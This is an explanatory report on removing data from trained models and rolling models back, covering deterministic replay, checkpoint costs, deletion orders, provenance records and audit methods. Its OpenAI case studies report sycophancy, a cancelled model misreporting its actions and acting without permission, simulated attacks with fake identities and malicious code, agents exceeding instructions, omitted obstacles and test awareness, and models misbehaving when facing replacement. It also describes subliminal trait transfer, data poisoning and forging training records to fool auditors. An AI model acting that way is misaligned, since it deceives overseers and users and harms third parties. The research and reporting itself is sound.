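Large models train on thousands of GPUs, where getting the same bits twice is harder. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 0.000001 gives 0.000001. GPUs normally add their parts of a gradient in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run.

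The remedy is to force a fixed order, which leaves some processors waiting. In a common implementation of attention, this reduced the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work to reduce this waiting. Their version ran the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast and processed whole layers about 5% faster, consistent with what they saw when training on thousands of GPUs. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

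Reported overheads are also small for other recent systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training code for its V4 models deterministic throughout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2% overhead for NVIDIA's training software Megatron Core. DeepSeek wanted determinism to help find the causes of hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss, so a developer may already have it for reasons unrelated to deletion.

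The 2% figure holds only when the developer repeats the run with the same arrangement of GPUs. A deletion request may arrive years later, when the cluster has a different size or its hardware is gone. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with 4-bit arithmetic and changed the arrangement every 40 steps. Ordinary training diverged from the reference run right after the first change, and its loss later differed by as much as 4.2%. Their method avoids rounding errors in sums, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. It gave identical weights and optimizer states through all the changes, and also on chips from AMD and NVIDIA. It added 12% to 61% to the time per step with large inputs. They tested it on at most four GPUs for 200 steps, which is far smaller than a pretraining run.

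In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) covered a whole pretraining run. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about four weeks. Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single device, such as an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits. One random seed determines the order of the training text, so the order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs and needs no manifest. However, training ran about five times slower than with optimised software.

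OPEN-1B was built for audits, and its data format creates a difficulty for deletion that did not arise in the tests on single examples. The program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so a window typically holds parts of several documents. Removing one document would shift all the text after it, which amounts to repacking. Leaving the document in place with a weight of zero isn't enough, because its text can still affect the model's predictions for the next document in the window. The developer would have to overwrite it with dummy text of the same length.

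Some decisions during training also depend on the data. Donaghy and colleagues skipped five updates whenever a gradient was abnormally large, which happened twice. If a deleted document had caused one of those large gradients, a replay that followed the original log would still skip the same updates, preserving a trace of the document.

Removing data doesn't require a bit-identical replay. A developer could load a clean checkpoint and continue without the forget set, using ordinary software that gives slightly different weights each time. The result would be one of the models that retraining could have produced, which in principle satisfies the definition by Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer needs only the checkpoint and a record of when each document was first used. Determinism lets an auditor check the work by repeating part of the replay and comparing the bits. Without it, the auditor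 can't prove from the final weights alone that the data was absent. Being able to make this check may justify a 2% slowdown, but it would hardly justify a fivefold one.

### What the checkpoints cost to store

An uncompressed checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes about 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per weight. This assumes 2 bytes for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 4 for each of the two running averages that AdamW keeps.

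Checkpoint size per weight varies with the training method. OPEN-1B keeps no precise copy of its weights, so each checkpoint takes 10 bytes per weight. Its checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, total about 13 terabytes. DeepSeek-V4 trains most of its weights with an optimizer called Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would also need about 10 bytes per weight.

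Storing one 14-terabyte checkpoint costs $322 a month at the price Bourtoule and colleagues quote, 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. The table shows the cost of storing different numbers of evenly spaced checkpoints. The last column shows the average extra repetition, which is half the distance between consecutive checkpoints because the first deleted example usually falls somewhere between them.

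| Checkpoints | Storage | Cost per month | Extra repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 terabytes | $3,220 | 5% of the run |
| 100 | 1.4 petabytes | $32,200 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | $322,000 | 0.05% |

Suppose the run cost $100 million. Going from 10 checkpoints to 100 saves an average of $4.5 million per replay and adds about $29,000 a month in storage costs, so it pays for itself with one replay every 13 years. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves another $450,000 per replay and adds about $290,000 a month, which is worthwhile only if the developer replays at least once every six or seven weeks. A developer who puts suspect data at the end of the run can do better by saving checkpoints often within that block and rarely before it.

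In the same $100 million run, 20 scattered deletions would cost about $95 million in repeated training no matter how many checkpoints the developer had kept, so storage is not the main obstacle.

### Old versions still contain the deleted data

Replay needs a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on the deleted data. Later checkpoints and the model in service are still influenced by that data, so to finish the removal, the developer has to delete them and replace them with the checkpoints and model produced by the replay.

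But the recent versions are the most useful for a rollback. Suppose a company removes a person's records on 1 June and discovers on 8 June that the new model has a serious fault. If it goes back to the version from 25 May, it puts a model trained on the person's data back into service. If it has deleted that version, it may have no sound version to restore. *TRACE* (2026) notes that companies offering models as a service often keep old versions for rollback, audits and debugging.

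Keeping the old version next to the new one can expose the deleted data more than the old version would alone, because comparing them can reveal what was removed. Several research groups have demonstrated this. Wu and colleagues also tested their attack on exact removal, described earlier, on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. They recommend that evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who has earlier checkpoints. *TRACE* reconstructs deleted text after approximate unlearning, without any of the original data. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that access to both versions also gave better reconstructions of images than the original model alone.

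*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a new model usually overwrites the old one, so attackers rarely have both. This is reasonable if a company keeps its weights private and deletes the old version. If the company keeps its checkpoints, an employee or intruder could copy both models. If the weights are public, anyone may already have the old version.

Bit-exact replay might make it easier to compare a model's weights before and after a deletion. Two ordinary training runs differ for many reasons, including data order and rounding. A replay holds these fixed, so every difference between the old and new weights results from the deletion.

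The log is a smaller privacy risk. Its manifest still lists the identifiers of the deleted examples, and an identifier such as an email address would reveal whose data it was. Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers with codes that only the holder of a secret key can link to a person. The original text may also remain in backups and caches, which a replay doesn't delete.

A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping checkpoints from before the suspect data for a long time and later ones for only a few weeks. When a removal request arrives, one replay can recreate all the later checkpoints of the same run. Fine-tuning has to be repeated separately for each fine-tuned version.

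Until the replay finishes, the old checkpoint is the only version unaffected by the deleted data. If that data came late in training, the checkpoint may be good enough to serve for a while. If it came early, the checkpoint is barely trained, and the company has to choose between serving a model that still contains the data and taking the model offline.

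## What OpenAI could and could not undo in 2025 and 2026

Companies keep old versions of their models mainly in case an update turns out badly. OpenAI discovered one bad update within days of release, found the cause of another fault only after it had spread through several versions, and caught a third before release. How much it could undo depended largely on how much later training had built on the fault.

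### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the new version was far too eager to please. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT places before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI gave this timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that week.

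The update was made with a new round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 10. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If the developer adds the ratings at half weight, the candid answer gets 10.5 points and the flattering one 11, so training now favours flattery. Neither signal is broken, and testing either one alone might not reveal the problem.

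The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

Restoring the earlier version was easy because it was finished and had been serving the same users a few days before. The fault had entered between two saved versions, so OpenAI could remove it without knowing which change had caused it. This also removed the good parts of the update, but those were only one update's worth of work. People had also had little time to build on the flattering version. Users' ratings of that version may remain, and they could teach a later model to flatter if OpenAI reused them without noting which version they were for.

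### The goblins

The goblin habit was much less harmful than the flattery but much harder to remove. OpenAI first measured it in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and staff checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

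Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff traced most of them to the "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for sounding nerdy scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

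The habit could spread in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed weights that the model also uses for its other personalities. The model's responses also went into later fine-tuning data, and training on them reinforced the habit. The second route matters more for rollback, because restoring old weights does not remove those responses from the data. The arrows in the diagram show only the order of events and the reuse of responses, because OpenAI does not specify which version's weights each new version started from.

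```
Checkpoint from before the Nerdy reward   <-- full rollback starts here
      |
      v
Nerdy reward favours creature words
      |
      v
GPT-5.1   "goblin" up 175% (November 2025)
      |
      v
GPT-5.4   larger rise, then OpenAI finds the cause (2026)

Responses with creature words --> fine-tuning data --> GPT-5.5

^
                   GPT-5.5 alone: restart before this fine-tuning
```

Rolling GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.4, as OpenAI had rolled GPT-4o back one version, would not have removed the habit, and neither would returning to GPT-5.1. For a full rollback, OpenAI would have had to start from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy reward first affected training and repeat everything that followed. It is uncertain how early that checkpoint would have to be, because OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

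OpenAI could probably have repaired just GPT-5.5 by restarting from the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning, cleaning the data and removing the reward. That assumes the pretraining text did not contain many of the earlier models' responses. OpenAI would still have had to repeat all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is a lot of work to make the model mention goblins less often.

OpenAI chose remedies that required less work. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI relies on the instruction it added to the Codex prompt. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the creature words. The habit therefore remains in the model's weights and is suppressed only where OpenAI applies the instruction.

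A filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the related references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that a wider search found. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that also covered frogs would have removed good text.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Even a perfect word filter might not be enough. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can acquire another's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted lists and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

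Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made one model give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Cloud, Le and colleagues had this model write lists of numbers, then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the filtered lists gave malicious answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from a normal source.

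The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and OpenAI told the researchers that these two started from the same initial weights. Shared initial weights therefore seem to matter more than anything a reader could find in the data.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its preference for owls is *a*, and it outputs the number *a* + *b*. The ancestor has *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so it outputs 5. A developer makes a teacher with a stronger preference for owls by raising *a* to 3, and the teacher outputs 6. A student then starts from the ancestor and trains to output 6. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each by 0.5. The student's preference for owls rises from 2 to 2.5, although its training data contained only the number 6.

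A student from another family might start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, and output 7. Training it to output 6 lowers both weights by 0.5, which reduces its preference for owls. The gap between its number and the teacher's comes mostly from the two networks' different starting weights, whereas the first student's gap came entirely from the owl training.

The argument extends to large networks when the changes are small. Let *t* be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and *J* the matrix that describes how the outputs on some text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the ancestor's by about *Jt*. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

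s = α · Jᵀ · J · t

where α is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

t · s = α · |Jt|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or, at worst, does not move in the teacher's direction. This holds for text on any subject. Cloud, Le and colleagues prove a more general version, but it covers only a single small step from a shared starting point, and real fine-tuning takes many steps.

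Later papers reach different conclusions about how robust the effect is. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that most of it came from a few tokens, at points where teachers with different hidden preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training largely stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a deliberate attack, built on the same idea, that worked on several models, including GPT-4.1, even after a different model had paraphrased every example.

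No such explanation is needed for the goblins, because the creature words were visible in the fine-tuning data. But a developer who deletes those words and keeps the rest of a contaminated model's responses may not remove all of the trait. It is safer to discard everything that model wrote and generate new responses with a version from before the fault. This requires a record of which model wrote each example.

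### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

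Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also kept working without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the task and continuing when the task gets difficult.

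If the same training produced both the persistence and the overreach, a rollback would remove both. Ward and colleagues' removable adapter, described earlier, is designed for this problem. With it, OpenAI could have tried to switch off the overreach and keep the persistence, if a monitor could distinguish them during training.

OpenAI caught the fault before release, so customers kept using GPT-6 Astra. But that version had problems too. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had invented fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it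 had described as real.

Three days before the cancellation, OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models because its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months. A pause gives a company time to add safeguards but does not change the model's weights.

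The cancellation did not delay OpenAI's other releases for long. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, came out on 29 September. OpenAI published safety results for a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The next Astra was GPT-6.2, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

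OpenAI announced in September that future versions of GPT-6 would use the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson reports. It did not specify a checkpoint, and the statement would be true of a successor built from any of these starting points:

| Starting point | Training to repeat | What could remain of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | All fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Anything from pretraining, or from reused data and rewards |
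| A checkpoint from partway through that later training | Everything after the checkpoint | Also anything learned before the checkpoint |
| The finished GPT-6.1 Astra | None, but OpenAI adds corrective training | Anything that the corrective training fails to change |

If the fault came from reinforcement learning, the first option is the cleanest rollback and the last is not a rollback. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. That warning applies most directly to the last option. A fresh start from the base model would give OpenAI a reason, apart from the tests, to think that the behaviour had gone.

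The results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show which option OpenAI took. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. This resembles the dishonesty about completed actions that contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The behavior may have carried over through weights or data, or the same kind of reward may have produced it again. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had repaired.

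Mowshowitz is pessimistic about the similar scores. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a similar score is now weaker evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI tried to reduce the missing obstacles by changing the prompt, as it had with the goblins. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex greatly reduce the omissions.

The cancelled model could still influence later ones if OpenAI used it internally to write training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues saw hidden traits pass most readily between models with a shared ancestor, and a successor built on the same base model would meet that condition. There is no public evidence that this happened. To rule it out, OpenAI would need records of which models generated each later model's training data, as well as which checkpoint each later model started from.

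### Errors found after release

Some faults cause no odd behaviour that users would notice, so developers can trace them only through the records. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety staff monitor it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's policy is not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because the model might learn to hide those signs. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company broke this policy by mistake when training GPT-5.4 Thinking, four generations of its Instant models, and two small models. A new automatic system found the error after those models had been released.

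Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear damage in its own models. It checked GPT-5.4 Instant by repeating the training, which it could do only because it still had what it needed.

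OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 as unaffected, meaning the error did not occur in GPT-5.5's own training. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model could inherit a flaw even if the error did not recur in its own training. To capture this, a checkpoint lineage has to record the rewards used in each run and the model that wrote each batch of training text, as well as the weights.

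### What a rollback cannot reach

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers. If other people had downloaded or stolen the weights, OpenAI could not have recalled them, and the same is true of FlexOlmo's published experts. Analytics Insight noted this risk for downloaded weights when OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests.

A rollback also doesn't change models that others have trained on the faulty model's outputs. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this kind of unauthorised copying for GPT-6.2, but these can't affect outputs that people have already collected. An outside company's model would probably pick up visible habits, such as the goblins, more easily than hidden ones, because it usually starts from a different base model. A model built from OpenAI's published weights would not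 have that protection against hidden habits.

Agents add another difficulty because they act outside the chat window. In one of the government incidents Condon describes, OpenAI's agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, and restoring an earlier model would not remove those posts.

People also come to depend on a particular version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days and kept it there until February 2026. Rolling back to an older version would also disrupt users. A business that had spent six months fitting its prompts and software to the new version would lose that work, and perhaps abilities that the older version never had. The flattering GPT-4o was in full service for only a few days,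 so few people had come to rely on it, whereas the models with the goblin habit were in use for months.

OpenAI could return to an old version in these cases only if it had kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests. It also cites safety, because Claude models had behaved badly in some tests when they faced replacement.

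This promise preserves the kind of fallback OpenAI used for GPT-4o. It would help less with a fault like the goblins, which may be present in every released version. To fix such a fault, the developer needs a checkpoint from partway through an earlier training run and the data and rewards to continue training from it, but the promise covers only finished models.

The promise also makes some allowance for cases where keeping old versions conflicts with deleting data. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude repeats the promise but makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights.

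## Deletion orders, data records and what an auditor can check

US regulators have been ordering companies to delete models since 2019. The best-documented case involves Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo-storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that Everalbum had combined faces from its users' photos with public pictures to train face-recognition models. According to the FTC (2021), the company had also switched on face recognition by default for most users, and had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them.

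### What a deletion order demands of the records

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users, such as pictures of their faces. It also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The order allowed Everalbum to keep a numerical description of a user's face if the user consented within the 90 days, but it made no such exception for a model trained on that user's photos. The company also could not keep a model by removing the photos' influence from it. If Everalbum had used SISA and put all the Ever photos in one of 20 shards, it might have argued that the order covered only that shard's model. If the photos had been spread over every shard, it would have had to delete all 20 models.

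The words "in part" make it hard to tell where the deletion should stop. Suppose model A trains on Ever photos. Model B starts from A's weights and trains on licensed photos. Model C starts from random weights, but A wrote the labels for its training pictures. The order clearly covers A, and it's hard to see how B could escape. C is debatable, because it never trained on an Ever photo but learned from a model that had. (OpenAI's goblin habit reached GPT-5.5 partly through this kind of reuse.)

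To answer such questions, a company needs a provenance record of where each piece of training data came from, the terms it was obtained under, and which models used it. It also needs a checkpoint lineage, which records which model each later model started from and the data and rewards used to train it. If nobody recorded who labelled C's pictures, the company can't show that C is unaffected, even though someone still has to sign the sworn statement.

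Everalbum's order required the company to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five. These records could not fill in data lineage that the company had failed to record during earlier training. The FTC could demand documents and interview staff, but the order did not require technical proof that the models had been deleted. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes a letter in which the FTC promised to publish the compliance report with trade secrets removed.

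### Later orders, and a change of direction

The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. The order in that case covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from data the company had improperly taken from Facebook users. In 2022 Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data of children under 13. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face-recognition images and the algorithms built with them, and to tell other companies holding them to do the same. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants have since adopted the remedy and extended it beyond unlawfully collected data.

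The FTC may now be ordering deletion less often. Law360 lists General Motors, which settled in January 2025, among the companies that faced deletion remedies under the previous chair, Lina Khan. In 2026 the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive handling of data, and the settlement requires neither deletion nor payment. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". One settlement is weak evidence of a new policy, and the older orders remain in force, including Everalbum's, which runs for at least 20 years.

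None of these cases involved a large language model. A regulator might hesitate to order the deletion of a model that cost $100 million to train and that thousands of businesses use, because the company would lose far more than it would by deleting a face-recognition model.

### Erasure under European law

The right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies in certain situations, such as when people withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company normally has one month to respond. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. The article doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on them depends on whether their weights count as personal data.

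The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could use it to identify people in the training data or extract their data with prompts. Regulators have to judge each model separately, and they expect the developer to have documents that support any claim that its model is anonymous.

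If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase that part of the dataset. Where this isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The Board gives retraining as an example of a remedy regulators may take into account, so a developer that can retrain one shard or replay training from a clean checkpoint has a good argument for keeping the rest of its work. The Board also mentions unlearning techniques but sets no test for them, so it is uncertain whether a regulator would accept suppression that a little fine-tuning can undo.

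A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and name any models that generated synthetic data. If they built on another company's model, they have to name that too.

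The summary does not list individual documents or record when the model trained on them. If a provider scraped a million domains, the summary would list about 100,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find its domain listed, but it couldn't tell which of its articles the provider had used. A small blog with 250 poisoned pages would probably not appear. The summary helps a rights holder decide whether to ask questions, but the provider needs much more detailed records to answer them.

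### A model with its records published

Ai2 published fuller records for OLMo 3, which it released in November 2025. They include the training text, the code and checkpoints from each stage of training. The model with 7 billion weights first trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then on 50 billion that included many long documents. Ai2 also published the data for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed.

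A tool called OlmoTrace connects the model's answers to this text by finding word sequences that appear in both. It keeps the longest and rarest sequences and shows up to ten matching documents for each. The search is fast because Ai2 prepares a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it. Each comparison with the middle of the remaining list rules out half of it, so searching the 4.6 trillion tokens in the tool's first version takes about 42 comparisons.

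OlmoTrace finds only exact wording. If a model learns a fact from an article and expresses it in new words, the tool may find nothing. A stock phrase, meanwhile, may match thousands of documents that had little to do with the answer. Its developers warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. The same kind of index may be more useful for removal, because a model developer can search it for the text of a withdrawn article and find copies from other websites that would otherwise stay in the training data.

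### When one source turns out to be bad

Suppose Ai2 discovers that a website in OLMo 3's training data contained 250 poisoned pages, or that Ai2 had no right to use the site. The table lists what it would need to find out.

| Question | What answers it | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents came from the site? | The web address stored with each document | No |
| Do other sites carry copies? | A searchable index of the training text | No, but reworded copies may be missed |
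| When did the model first train on one? | The order of the training data | No |
| Which checkpoints and models came later? | The checkpoint lineage | No |
| Did any of those models write training data for others? | A record of which model wrote each example | No |
| Did the poison work? | Tests with the trigger phrase on earlier and later checkpoints | No |
| How would the model behave without the site? | A model trained without it | Yes |

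How much training Ai2 would have to repeat depends on when the 250 pages appeared. If they appeared only in the second stage, Ai2 could restart from the end of the first. It would repeat 150 billion tokens of pretraining, about 2.5% of the total, and then all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the pages were scattered through the first stage, it would have to repeat nearly everything. The timing is easy to look up for OPEN-1B, the model built for audits, because Donaghy and colleagues designed its data loader to save a small position record, which includes how many documents the run has taken from each source.

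Tests on checkpoints are useful for a poisoned source but not for an unlicensed one. If the trigger phrase has no effect on the final model, Ai2 might reasonably decide to keep the model and exclude the pages from the next one's training data. But a publisher could object to Ai2 using its articles without a licence even if no test could detect an effect on the model. Testing for poison also requires knowing the trigger. Without it, Ai2 can use the records to identify the pages but not to determine how they affected the model.

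The records also cover only Ai2's own work. Some of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data consists of answers written by Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has published Qwen3's weights but not its training data. If Qwen3 had learned from the same unlicensed articles, nobody could tell from OLMo 3's records.

### Honouring opt-outs before training

Data takes the least work to remove before training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away, but many added restrictions only after crawlers had copied their pages. The Swiss team behind Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights released in September 2025, applied such restrictions retroactively. It collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the pages of sites that had opted out by then, including pages from crawls as old as 2013.

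This removed about 8% of the team's English tokens and 4% of its tokens in other languages. In a related study of models with 1.5 billion weights, researchers in Lausanne found that respecting opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when they also left out the major publishers. The loss therefore depends on who opts out, and it could grow if more of the best sources do.

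Filtering by website misses copies elsewhere, such as a newspaper article that someone pasted into a forum. It also can't deal with objections that arrive after training. For personal data, the Apertus team plans to publish a regularly updated file of coded deletion requests. The team advises anyone running the model to filter its output with this file, but a user who downloads the weights can ignore the filter.

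### Different data, same weights

Good records help a developer find out what happened. An outsider who doesn't trust the developer has a harder problem, because the developer could have altered the records. It would be convenient if the outsider could inspect the finished weights instead.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* why this doesn't work. In the toy network from earlier, a batch of 4 and 10 moves the weight from 0 to 3.5, which is half of their average. A batch of 6 and 8 has the same average, so it moves the weight to 3.5 too. If someone asks the developer to remove the 10, the developer can leave the weight alone and claim to have trained on 6 and 8, and an auditor can't disprove the claim from the weight alone.

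In a real network, two batches rarely have exactly the same average gradient, but large batches come close. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over all the weights, and b the number of examples in a batch. The probability that a random batch's average gradient is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

σ² / (b · ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 1% for a batch of 10,000. The averages of two independent batches of that size therefore have at least a 98% chance of both being within 0.1 of the overall average, and so within 0.2 of each other.

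Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To hide the use of a picture, they drew many random batches from the rest of the data and kept the batch whose update best matched the real update, a method they call forging. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 0.000001. Even when they drew from a pool of only 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below 0.0001.

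This argument is strongest against claims that a model did *not* learn from a document. If a model recites a long private letter word for word, the letter was almost certainly in its training data, even though some other dataset could in theory have produced the same weights. But a model's failure to recite the letter is little evidence that it wasn't trained on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that statistical membership tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a particular record was used, especially in large models.

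Testing a model through a company's service is an even weaker check, because the company controls the answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a company can produce outputs that look like unlearning without changing the model. For example, the company could recognise questions about a deleted record and answer them vaguely.

### Proof-of-learning

Since an auditor can't settle the matter from weights or outputs, they have to check the training procedure, and the developer needs to keep evidence of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log of training. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, a digital fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and compares the resulting weights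 with the next checkpoint in the log. Those k steps pass the check if the weights are close enough.

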